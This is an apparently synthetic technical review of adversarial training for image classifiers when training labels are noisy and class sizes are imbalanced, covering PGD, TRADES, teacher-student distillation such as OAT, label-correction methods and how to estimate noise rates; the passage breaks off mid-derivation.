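# Using a separately trained teacher to guide an adversarially robust student when labels are noisy and imbalanced

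## The problem, the two models and the terms

Adversarial training is the leading method for making an image classifier withstand small malicious changes to its input. It trains the classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, on images altered in this way. Most published work on the method assumes that the training labels are correct and that every class has plenty of examples. Datasets gathered from the web or labelled by crowd workers often have wrong labels and too few examples of some classes.

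One remedy uses two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on the noisy, imbalanced data, then supplies better labels and a better estimate of how many examples each class has. The student goes through adversarial training on the teacher's labels, and only the student is deployed. *Omnipotent Adversarial Training in the Wild* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method of this kind, called OAT, and describes it as the first adversarial training strategy for data that are both noisy and imbalanced. It calls the teacher an oracle. Most other evidence on the subject comes from studies of noise or imbalance alone, or of teachers and students trained on clean labels.

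### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, within a small fixed limit, to make a model err. For small images the limit is commonly 8/255, as in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025). Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Adversarial examples can sharply reduce an undefended network's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a network trained on handwritten digits classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack that allowed larger changes than 8/255.

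Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $S$ the set of permitted changes to the image. The loss $L$ grows as the network's output departs from the label. The inner maximisation attacks the current network by searching for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image. Training repeats both steps for every batch of images, so the attacks adapt as the network changes. The label $y$ both steers the attack and sets the answer that the network must learn to give.

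Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

The gradient shows which way each colour value must move to raise the loss. Each step moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has crossed the limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. OAT takes 10 steps of the same size.

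A common variant called TRADES gives the label less to do. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the error under attack into two parts: the inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and the inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their loss has a term for each:

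$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ L(f(x),y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x),f(x')) \Big\}$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted versions of $x$. The second term compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the original, and contains no label at all. A wrong label still does harm through the first term, but it no longer steers the attack directly. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unmodified images fell from 88.64% to 84.92%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 49.14% to 56.61%. Both methods are expensive. Zhang and colleagues put adversarial training at typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

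Those two percentages are the clean accuracy (the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly) and the robust accuracy (the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack). The attack has to be stated because robust accuracy depends on it. For example, one CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. A robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Most recent papers report it under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with no parameters to tune.

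Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. Late in training, it often falls on test data while still rising on the training data, which is called robust overfitting. When Li and colleagues ran ordinary PGD training on clean, balanced CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.83% at the best checkpoint and 41.90% at the end, although clean accuracy rose over the same period.

### Wrong labels and uneven classes

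The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. A survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, reports noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets. Li and colleagues cite a rate of about 38.5% for Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing images.

The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. A transition matrix describes this pattern, with entry $T_{ij}$ giving the probability that an example of true class $i$ is labeled $j$. Under symmetric noise with rate $\tau$ and $c$ classes, a label stays correct with probability $1-\tau$, and each wrong label has probability $\tau/(c-1)$. Under asymmetric noise, the errors concentrate on a similar class. For example, Song and colleagues note that an annotator is more likely to label a dog "cat" than "fish", and Li and colleagues mislabel trucks as automobiles and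 deer as horses in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The extreme case is pair noise, where all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

The same noise rate can affect the labels very differently under the two patterns. With ten classes and a noise rate of 60%, symmetric noise leaves 40% of the trucks with the label "truck" and gives each other label to under 7% of them, so the correct label is still the most common. Pair noise gives 60% of the trucks the label "automobile", so the correct label is in the minority. Both patterns are simplifications, since in practice the chance of an error also depends on the image, and a blurred photo of a dog is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. Song and colleagues note that few methods address noise that depends on the image.

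Papers also define symmetric label noise differently. Li and colleagues draw each incorrect label from the wrong classes only. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020) describes drawing the replacement label from all the classes, including the true one, so a nominal noise rate of 60% on CIFAR-10 leaves about 54% of the labels wrong.

The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Classes with many examples are called head classes and those with few are called tail classes. A dataset with a few head classes and many tail classes is long-tailed. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. To imitate a long tail, researchers remove images so that each class is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor. At a ratio of 50, the largest class keeps 5,000 images, the smallest keeps 100, and about 14,000 of the 50,000 remain. Li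 and colleagues report the inverse of this ratio, so their 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 correspond to ratios of 10, 20 and 50.

Wrong labels make the class counts wrong too, so the imbalance ratio in the given labels can be far from the true one. In their combined experiments, Li and colleagues first corrupt the labels and then thin the classes according to the corrupted labels. With 40% symmetric noise and a ratio of 50 in the given labels, the smallest class has about 60 correctly labelled images, but about 600 more of its images remain under other labels. The largest class actually has about 3,400 images, so the true ratio is near 5. A correction for rare classes that relies on the given counts may therefore correct for an imbalance that is not there. The true ratio cannot be calculated for Clothing1M, because the 100,000-image subset that Li and colleagues used has no verified labels.

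### Distillation, and its purpose in this setting

Distillation means training a student to match a teacher's outputs. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present form. It builds on the observation that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers carry information. For example, the network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

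A network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and higher values spread the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher outputs the logits 6, 2 and −2 for a picture of a BMW.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (hard) label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
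| Soft label, $T=1$ | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Soft label, $T=4$ | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A soft label gives a probability for each class instead of naming a single class. The student trains on it with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $i$. Hinton and colleagues found that it worked best to add a second loss, with a small weight, on the correct labels when these are known.

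Their purpose was to compress what a large model had learned into a model small enough to deploy. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller network's errors fell to 74 when it also trained on the large network's soft labels. The labels in that experiment were reliable, and the teacher's advantage came from its size and how it was trained.

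When the data is flawed, the teacher's purpose is to repair the supervision itself. If an annotator has marked the BMW as a garbage truck, the hard label becomes (0, 1, 0) and pushes the student towards the error. A teacher that still gives the BMW class a probability of 0.98 removes most of the damage. How accurately the teacher labels the training images therefore matters more than its size. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier findings that a student with the same capacity as its teacher can match or beat it. OAT uses the same architecture for both models, as do Cho and colleagues.

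There is evidence that distillation helps against wrong labels in ordinary, non-adversarial training. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* corrupted CIFAR-10 labels at several rates and concluded that distillation copes with noisy labels better than standard training. However, one of its methods, which starts without a trained teacher, helped at the lower rates but did significant harm at a rate of 0.6.

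The teacher does not have to be robust. A standard teacher, such as OAT's, is trained on ordinary inputs, while a robust teacher, such as that of Cho and colleagues, has itself gone through adversarial training.

### The pipeline

The work falls into five steps.

1. **Inspect the data.** Estimate the noise rate, find out which classes annotators confuse, and count the examples per class, bearing in mind that the counts inherit the label errors.
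2. **Train the teacher** on the flawed data, with measures to stop it from memorising wrong labels or neglecting tail classes.
3. **Relabel.** Run the teacher over the training set and store its soft labels, or a single class for each image (a pseudo-label, meaning a label that a model and not a person has assigned). Replacing or blending only the suspect labels is known as label refurbishment. Then count the classes again.
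4. **Train the student** adversarially on the new labels. To offset imbalance, OAT adds the logarithm of each class's new count to the student's logits during training, a technique called logit adjustment.
5. **Test the student** for clean and robust accuracy on data with trustworthy labels, class by class as well as overall.

The steps need not run strictly in order. Cho and colleagues train the teacher for 30 epochs (passes through the data), freeze it, and then train the student for 100. This lets a practitioner check the teacher's labels before training the student, which takes most of the compute. OAT repeats steps 2 to 4 in every epoch, so the labels change while the student trains. Early mistakes can disappear as the teacher improves, but there is no single relabelled dataset to inspect.

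### Where the method comes from

Two years after Hinton and colleagues published distillation, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (2017) applied it to label errors, using a small clean dataset to guide training on a large noisy one. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) introduced robust self-training. In the version described in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), a standard model supplies the targets for unlabelled images and a robust model trains on them. Robust distillation, in which a robust teacher guides a usually smaller student on adversarial examples, began in 2020 with a method called ARD. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trace its successors: RSLAD and IAD in 2021, AdaAD in 2023 and IGDM in 2025. These differ mainly in how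 much the teacher is used to make the adversarial examples and how much weight its output gets. In 2023, OAT applied the two-model arrangement to data with noisy and imbalanced labels. For data with few labels, *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) kept updating the model that produces the pseudo-labels while the robust student trained. In 2025, Cho and colleagues used a class-balanced teacher for long-tailed data. Lee and Chung (2025) also showed that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student, and Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offered a theory of why. *CARE* (2026), on long-tailed data with noisy labels, and *Taming the Long Tail* (2026), on rebalancing adversarial training, both appeared in May 2026.

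## What wrong and uneven labels do to adversarial training

Adversarial training uses each label twice, first to generate the attack and then as the training target. A wrong label therefore corrupts both the image and the target, whereas in ordinary training it corrupts only the target. Uneven class sizes push the decision boundary towards the rare classes, and adversarial training pushes it further.

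### Aiming the attack with a wrong label

The effect is easiest to see with two classes, +1 and −1, and a linear classifier whose score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ gives the predicted class by its sign. If the true class is $y$, the margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. The attacker raises the loss for the given label $\tilde y$, which may differ from $y$, by moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that counts against $\tilde y$. The margin becomes

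$$m' = m - y\tilde y\,\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With a correct label, $y\tilde y=1$ and the margin shrinks. With a wrong label, $y\tilde y=-1$ and the margin grows by the same amount. The attack has pushed the input deeper into its true class, so the example is no longer adversarial.

Suppose an example's margin is 0.5 and the attack can shift it by 1. If the label is correct, the attack lowers the margin to −0.5, producing a misclassified example worth learning from. If the label is wrong, the attack raises the margin to 1.5, and the outer step then trains the network to put this unusually clear example in the wrong class. Under the logistic loss, a wrong label gives the loss a gradient with respect to the score whose size equals the probability the network gives the true class. The attack raises that probability from 0.62 to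 0.82, making the gradient about a third larger.

*FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in surveillance video, makes the same argument for its two classes, normal and anomalous, and adds that the contradictory signals lead the network to overfit the wrong labels. One experiment varied the threshold at which a model labels footage as anomalous. On traffic videos, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the detection score within abnormal videos from 50.9 to 58.7 on unmodified footage (100 is perfect and 50 is chance), but cut it from 30.0 to 11.0 under attack. This fits the idea that adversarial training is more sensitive to labelling errors, although the threshold is only an indirect measure of them.

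With more than two classes, there is no single opposite direction: raising the cross-entropy for the given class pushes that class's logit down and the other logits up, each in proportion to its current probability. Once a network recognises trucks, an attack on a truck labelled "automobile" therefore mostly strengthens "truck". *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) isolated this effect on CIFAR-10 by flipping up to half of the labels used for the attack while keeping the correct labels as training targets. Flipping more labels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The misdirected examples resembled ordinary images, so the network was in effect training on fewer adversarial examples.

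*Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu), a theoretical study of two-class data, also concludes that attacking mislabelled examples harms the robust model. It proposes reversing the perturbation on images with suspect labels so that it lowers the loss. With two classes, lowering the loss for the wrong label is the same as attacking the true one. The reversal therefore corrects the direction of the perturbation, but the model still trains on the wrong label.

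### How far accuracy falls

Li and colleagues measured the combined effect of both uses on balanced CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. They describe the noise as asymmetric in their table's caption, but as symmetric in its header and in the text. All figures below are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Noise rate | PGD training: clean, best | PGD training: robust, best | PGD training: robust, last | TRADES: robust, best | TRADES: robust, last |
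|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.92 | 47.83 | 41.90 | 48.63 | 46.45 |
| 20% | 79.90 | 46.83 | 32.78 | 45.56 | 40.76 |
| 40% | 74.80 | 44.88 | 32.44 | 42.40 | 31.72 |
| 60% | 66.97 | 40.70 | 32.65 | 37.62 | 18.06 |

Neither method converged at a noise rate of 80%. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD training also failed to converge at that rate.

At the best checkpoint, a noise rate of 60% lowers PGD training's robust accuracy by 7 points and its clean accuracy by 16 points. These figures may understate the damage in practice, because Li and colleagues chose that checkpoint by its robustness on the test set, whose labels are correct. A practitioner without trustworthy validation labels cannot make the same choice and may end up nearer the last checkpoint, where a noise rate of just 20% cuts robust accuracy from 41.90% to 32.78%. Clean accuracy can also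 decline late in training, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) call double overfitting in *Nrat*. In their PGD training with 40% symmetric noise, clean accuracy fell from 77.25% to 69.21%.

The attack in TRADES does not use the label, yet the TRADES columns show that the method ends at 18.06% with 60% noise, well below PGD training. Wrong labels can evidently do severe harm as training targets even when they don't misdirect the attack.

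Asymmetric noise at a nominal 60% does more damage, lowering PGD training to 51.83% clean and 35.01% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. Li and colleagues list only four affected classes. If that list is complete, 24% of all labels are wrong, but the share is 60% within those classes, so a network that learns the most common label for each learns the wrong one. The noise also makes balanced data look imbalanced. With 5,000 images per class, 2,000 would be labeled "truck" and 8,000 "automobile".

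Noise and imbalance together reduce robust accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. With correct labels and an imbalance ratio of 10, PGD training reached 72.27% clean and 35.31% robust accuracy. Adding 60% symmetric noise lowered these to 31.42% and 20.97%. Robust accuracy was 27 points lower than with correctly labeled, balanced data, whereas the losses from noise alone and imbalance alone add up to 20. Part of the difference is probably due to having less usable data. At this noise rate, the balanced set has about 20,000 correct labels and the imbalanced set has about 8,000.

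Li and colleagues also report that PGD training failed to converge at a ratio of 50, even with correct labels. Cho and colleagues trained the same architecture at that ratio and reached 27.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the failure depends on the training settings.

### Networks that correct their own labels

A network trained on noisy labels tends to learn the correct ones first. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Several methods use this early period to let the robust network improve its own supervision, without a separate teacher.

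Self-adaptive training refurbishes the labels with the network's own confidence scores. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and adds a loss term that holds new predictions close to it, which discourages overconfidence. Self-guided label refinement, from Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, writes the running average into the label itself:

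$$\mathbf{y}=r\,\tilde p_t+(1-r)\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}},\qquad \tilde p_t=\alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde f_t$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}}$ is the given label and $\tilde f_t$ mixes the network's current outputs on the original and the attacked image. The weight $r$ sets how much the network's predictions can override the given label, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes.

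These methods also reduce robust overfitting on datasets without added label noise. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues report 47.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 40.2% at the last. Temporal ensembling gave 50.6% and 49.6%, and their own method gave 51.2% and 50.2%. They argue that even a clean dataset contains a kind of label noise, because an attacked image keeps the original's label even though the attack has changed its true label distribution.

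Correcting wrong labels is harder. For the true class to outrank the wrong one in the blended label, the network must give the true class a probability more than $(1-r)/r$ higher than the wrong class. At $r=0.2$ the gap would have to exceed 4, which is impossible. At $r=0.6$ it must exceed 0.67, and at $r=0.8$ it must exceed 0.25. On data without added noise, Yu and colleagues found that raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8 cut clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%. The settings that work best on clean labels can therefore reduce the weight of a wrong label but not overturn it. Reducing the weight still helps somewhat. With 40% noise, the method kept training accuracy below the share of correct labels, whereas with hard labels training accuracy approached 100%. The evidence is a set of accuracy curves, without AutoAttack scores.

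Li and colleagues tested the other two methods under heavier noise. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10.

| | Clean, balanced | 60% symmetric noise | Ratio 10 | Ratio 10 and 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92 / 47.83 | 66.97 / 40.70 | 72.27 / 35.31 | 31.42 / 20.97 |
| Self-adaptive training | 72.79 / 45.39 | 50.91 / 36.30 | 66.32 / 34.95 | 18.69 / 16.70 |
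| Temporal ensembling | 82.49 / 50.37 | 65.51 / 42.50 | 67.38 / 35.93 | 20.62 / 17.10 |

Temporal ensembling keeps a small lead in robust accuracy when the labels are only noisy, but when they are also imbalanced, both methods do worse than PGD training without any correction.

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training undermines self-correction because it makes a network less confident and slower to converge. With lower confidence, the network rarely produces the large gap in probability needed to overturn a label. Because it converges slowly, it has also learned less by the time it starts to memorise wrong labels. It therefore corrects labels using less accurate predictions, and the resulting errors make its later predictions worse. This explains only part of self-adaptive training's results, because that method was already 10 points behind in clean accuracy when trained on correct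 labels. With 60% noise, it was 16 points behind.

Another relabelling method shows a similar weakness. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed relabelling suspect images before attacking them. *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and a perturbation limit of 2/255. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 47.16% to 53.37% but cut accuracy under PGD from 41.54% to 35.16%. Hu, Yang and colleagues suggest that an imperfect classifier adds new wrong labels as it removes old ones.

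### Tolerating or discarding suspect labels

An alternative is to leave the labels alone and change the loss. Some losses have a constant sum over the classes: $\sum_j L(f(x),j)=C$ for every image. Under symmetric noise with rate $\tau$ and $K$ classes, the expected loss on an image of true class $y$ is then

$$(1-\tau)L_y+\frac{\tau}{K-1}(C-L_y)=\Big(1-\frac{\tau K}{K-1}\Big)L_y+\text{constant}$$

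where $L_y$ is the loss for the true class. As long as the factor in front of $L_y$ is positive, the network that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. With ten classes this holds up to a noise rate of 90%. The guarantee concerns the minimum and gives no assurance that training will reach it.

Cross-entropy lacks this property. NRAT, from Chen and colleagues, starts from TRADES and replaces the cross-entropy term with two losses that have the property. One is cross-entropy divided by its sum over all possible labels. The other is reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction. NRAT also makes the comparison between the outputs on original and attacked images symmetric. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.00% at the best checkpoint and 47.15% at the last, compared with 45.68% and 24.47% for TRADES.

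The advantage is smaller under asymmetric noise. At a 40% noise rate, NRAT beat TRADES at the best checkpoint (49.62% to 47.67%) but trailed it at the last (37.42% to 38.91%). Chen and colleagues explain that tolerance to asymmetric noise requires a classifier that makes almost no errors on clean labels. No such classifier exists for attacked CIFAR-10 images, where they put the best robust accuracy below 70%.

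These scores should not be compared with those from other papers. At 20% symmetric noise, Chen and colleagues report 54.67% for TRADES, while Li and colleagues report 45.56% with the same architecture. One NRAT variant scored higher at 40% noise than at 20%. Another model in the study had under 30% clean accuracy and over 60% robust accuracy, which should be impossible because the attacker may leave an image unchanged.

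Hu and colleagues discard suspect examples instead. Their method sorts the attacked examples by loss and averages only the middle losses. It drops the largest losses because they often come from wrong labels, and the smallest because they mostly come from easy majority examples. With 20% symmetric noise and a limit of 8/255, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.89% to 12.22% on CIFAR-100, but only from 23.06% to 23.35% on CIFAR-10. The user must choose both cut-offs, which Hu and colleagues did by grid search.

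On imbalanced data, discarding high-loss images risks removing correctly labelled images from rare classes, since these often have large losses too. Even without imbalance, heavy trimming can remove useful information. In an experiment with PGD-trained networks in *rSDNet* (2026), clean accuracy was 65.16% with ordinary cross-entropy and below 47% with a trimmed loss at trimming levels of 0.1 or more.

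### Why adversarial training hurts rare classes

Cho and colleagues analysed imbalance with correct labels in a model that can be solved exactly. The head class +1 is $r$ times as common as the tail class −1. Each input has $n$ features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta$ for the head class or $-\eta$ for the tail class. The attacker can move each feature by up to $\epsilon$, which is less than $\eta$.

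The best classifier for unmodified inputs adds up the features and predicts the head class when the sum exceeds $-\ln r/(2\eta)$. This threshold is on the tail's side of zero because the head class is more common. An attack can move each class $\epsilon$ closer to the other, so the best classifier against attacks replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$. Because the classes overlap more, the features carry less information and the classifier relies more on class frequency, which moves the threshold further toward the tail class.

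The robust errors on the tail class are

$$R_{\text{natural}}=\Phi\Big(-\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,\eta}\Big),\qquad R_{\text{robust}}=\Phi\Big(-\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon)}\Big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The formulas differ only in the last denominator. It is smaller for the robust classifier, so whenever $r$ exceeds 1, the robust classifier has the higher error on attacked tail examples. With $n=2$, $\eta=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $r=5$, the results are as follows.

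| | Natural classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the sum of features | −0.80 | −1.61 |
| Tail error, unmodified inputs | 19.9% | 39.1% |
| Tail error, under attack | 44.5% | 66.7% |
| Head error, under attack | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| Overall error, under attack | 15.8% | 13.8% |

The average tail example has a sum of −2, and an attack can raise it to −1. The robust classifier misclassifies more than half of the attacked tail examples because −1 is past its threshold. It is still the better classifier overall, because five of every six examples belong to the head class. Overall robust accuracy can therefore improve while accuracy on the tail class falls. With equal classes, $\ln r$ is zero and both classifiers have a robust error of 24.0%.

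Cho and colleagues found the same pattern on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Under a PGD attack limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, adversarial training had better robust accuracy overall, but ordinary training did better on the tail classes. Ordinary training offers little protection in any class at the usual 8/255. At 8/255 and an imbalance ratio of 50, PGD training reached 29.30% robust accuracy overall and 1.0% on the tail. This low tail accuracy is why Cho and colleagues use a teacher trained on class-balanced data, and why methods such as RoBal correct for class size during training.

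### How noise makes imbalance worse

A low noise rate in a head class can make a large share of a tail class's labels wrong. Suppose a head class has 5,000 images and a tail class has 100, and annotators give the tail label to 2% of the head images. The tail label now covers 200 images, and half of them are mislabeled, although only about 2% of all labels are wrong. The apparent head-to-tail ratio also falls from 50 to 24.5. In general, if a share $\rho$ of the head class receives the tail label and the true ratio is $R$, the share of wrong labels in the tail class is $\rho R/(1+\rho R)$. With a true ratio of 10, the same 2% noise rate would make 17% of the tail labels wrong.

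Correcting for imbalance can amplify these errors. If both classes are given equal total weight, each image labelled as tail counts 24.5 times as much as one labelled as head, and half of that extra weight goes to mislabelled head images.

Symmetric noise at high rates has a more extreme effect. In a ten-class dataset with a true imbalance ratio of 50, as in long-tailed CIFAR-10, corrupting 40% of the labels leaves about 680 images with the smallest class's label, and only 60 of them belong to that class. The ratio computed from the given labels is about 5. The combined tests of Li and colleagues do not reproduce this effect. They add symmetric noise before thinning the classes, which leaves the same share of correct labels in every class, 60% in this example. Their results may therefore understate the harm to tail classes in data that were long-tailed before labelling.

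### When label noise helps

Some evidence suggests that label noise can be useful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images using the correct labels, then flipped some of the labels for the learning step. This reduced robust overfitting, and robust accuracy at the final epoch rose with the noise rate in tests up to 30%. Flipping the same labels for the attack as well gave very similar results. Noise above 30% destabilised training, especially early on. Their method, NoiLIn, therefore starts with a small share of flipped labels and increases it when robust accuracy on validation data falls. Adding NoiLIn to a strong variant of TRADES on a large network raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points without reducing accuracy under AutoAttack.

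This is consistent with the losses in the first table because the noise is of a different kind. Zhang, Xu and colleagues start from correct labels and draw new random flips throughout training, so an image with a wrong label in one epoch will probably have its correct label in the next. Averaged over many draws, a 30% flip rate with ten classes is equivalent to a soft label that gives the true class 0.70 and each other class 0.033. The network therefore has no fixed error to memorise, whereas an annotator's mistake is the same in every epoch and makes overfitting worse. In tests by Li and colleagues, the gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints of PGD training grew from 6 points on clean labels to 14 points at 20% noise. Deliberate noise is therefore an option once the labels are mostly correct, but it does not replace correcting them.

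Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, proved that adversarial training yields robust linear two-class classifiers despite label noise. With a suitable loss, the robust error is at most a multiple of the lowest any such classifier can achieve. For attacks that limit the change to each input value, that multiple grows with the fourth root of the number of values. The root is about 7.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, so the guarantee is loose. It also does not cover deep networks.

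### Estimating noise and imbalance in one's own data

The choice between these remedies depends on the noise rate, its pattern and the true class sizes. A practitioner can estimate all three by relabelling a sample.

1. **Sample within each given class.** A simple random sample of 200 images from the two-class example above would contain only about 8 with the tail label.
2. **Relabel without showing the given label.** Ideally two careful annotators work independently and a third settles disagreements, since errors in the new labels will bias every estimate.
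3. **Count the outcomes.** Let $N_j$ be the number of images in the dataset with given label $j$, $s_j$ the number of those relabelled, and $c_{ij}$ the number of those whose true class turns out to be $i$.

The estimates of the noise rate, the true class sizes and the transition matrix are then

$$\hat\tau=\sum_j\frac{N_j}{N}\Big(1-\frac{c_{jj}}{s_j}\Big),\qquad \hat N_i=\sum_j N_j\frac{c_{ij}}{s_j},\qquad \hat T_{ij}=\frac{N_j\,c_{ij}/s_j}{\hat N_i}$$

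where $N$ is the total number of images. The estimated true imbalance ratio is the largest $\hat N_i$ divided by the smallest.

In the two-class example, 4,900 images carry the head label and 200 the tail label. Suppose the annotators check 100 of each, confirm every head label and find 50 of the tail labels wrong. The estimated class sizes are then 5,000 and 100, so the ratio is 50 instead of the apparent 24.5, and the noise rate is 2%. The transition matrix shows that 2% of head images receive the tail label. If it also shows that images of some class receive a wrong label more often than the correct one, a model trained on these labels is likely to learn the error.

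Estimates from small samples are imprecise. If 50 of 100 sampled tail labels are wrong, the 95% interval for the share of wrong tail labels runs from about 40% to 60%, which puts the true ratio between about 42 and 63. Head classes need larger samples than their low error rates suggest. If a check of 100 head labels finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 147 images. If those were all tail images, the tail class would be more than twice its estimated size. Checking 600 head labels without finding an error would lower the limit to 0.5%, or about 25 images.

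A trained network can help find likely label errors. Zhu and colleagues studied noisy labels using the number of PGD steps needed to attack an image successfully, which measures how robust the network is around that image. A mislabelled image that the network assigns to its true class needs no steps, because the prediction already differs from the given label. A correctly labelled image that the network misclassifies also needs none, and such images are common in tail classes. The count can rank images for checking, but images picked this way should stay out of the sample used to estimate the noise rate, because they would inflate it.

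## Why a teacher's labels can be better than the labels given

A teacher trained on noisy labels can still label the same images more accurately than the annotators did, mainly because a network fits many similar images at once, so independent errors in their labels tend to cancel. A teacher's labels can also help in adversarial training. Robustness takes far more images than ordinary accuracy, but not far more correct labels, so an ordinary classifier can label the extra images. An attack also changes what an image shows, so a soft label can suit the attacked image better than even a correct hard label.

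### Averaging over similar images

Suppose a network cannot tell 100 photos of trucks apart, and symmetric noise has corrupted 40% of their labels. About 60 photos are labelled "truck", and four or five are labelled with each of the other nine classes. The network must give all the photos the same output, and the output with the lowest total cross-entropy is the average of their labels, which is 0.60 for "truck" and about 0.04 for each other class. The top class is then correct for all 100 photos, including the 40 with wrong labels. This works only if similar images belong to the same class, the errors don't concentrate on one wrong class, and the network doesn't memorise individual labels.

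Real networks lie somewhere between averaging and memorising. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out the balance for self-distillation, where teacher and student share an architecture. They fixed the network's features and trained only its last layer, first on the given labels and then repeatedly on the previous model's soft labels. The output of model number $t$ for image $i$ is approximately

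$$\mathbf{y}_i^{(t)} = a^t\,\mathbf{e}_i + (b^t-a^t)\,\bar{\mathbf{e}}_i + \frac{1-b^t}{K}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the given hard label, $\bar{\mathbf{e}}_i$ is the average of the given labels over the image's true class, and the last term spreads probability evenly over the $K$ classes. The constants satisfy $0<a<b<1$ and depend on the regularisation and on how similar the features are. The teacher is model 1 and its first student is model 2. Since $a^t$ shrinks faster than $b^t$, each round gives the class average more weight relative to the individual label.

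Every image ends up in its true class if, for every class $k$ and every wrong label $j$,

$$T_{kk} > T_{kj} + \frac{1}{(b/a)^t-1}$$

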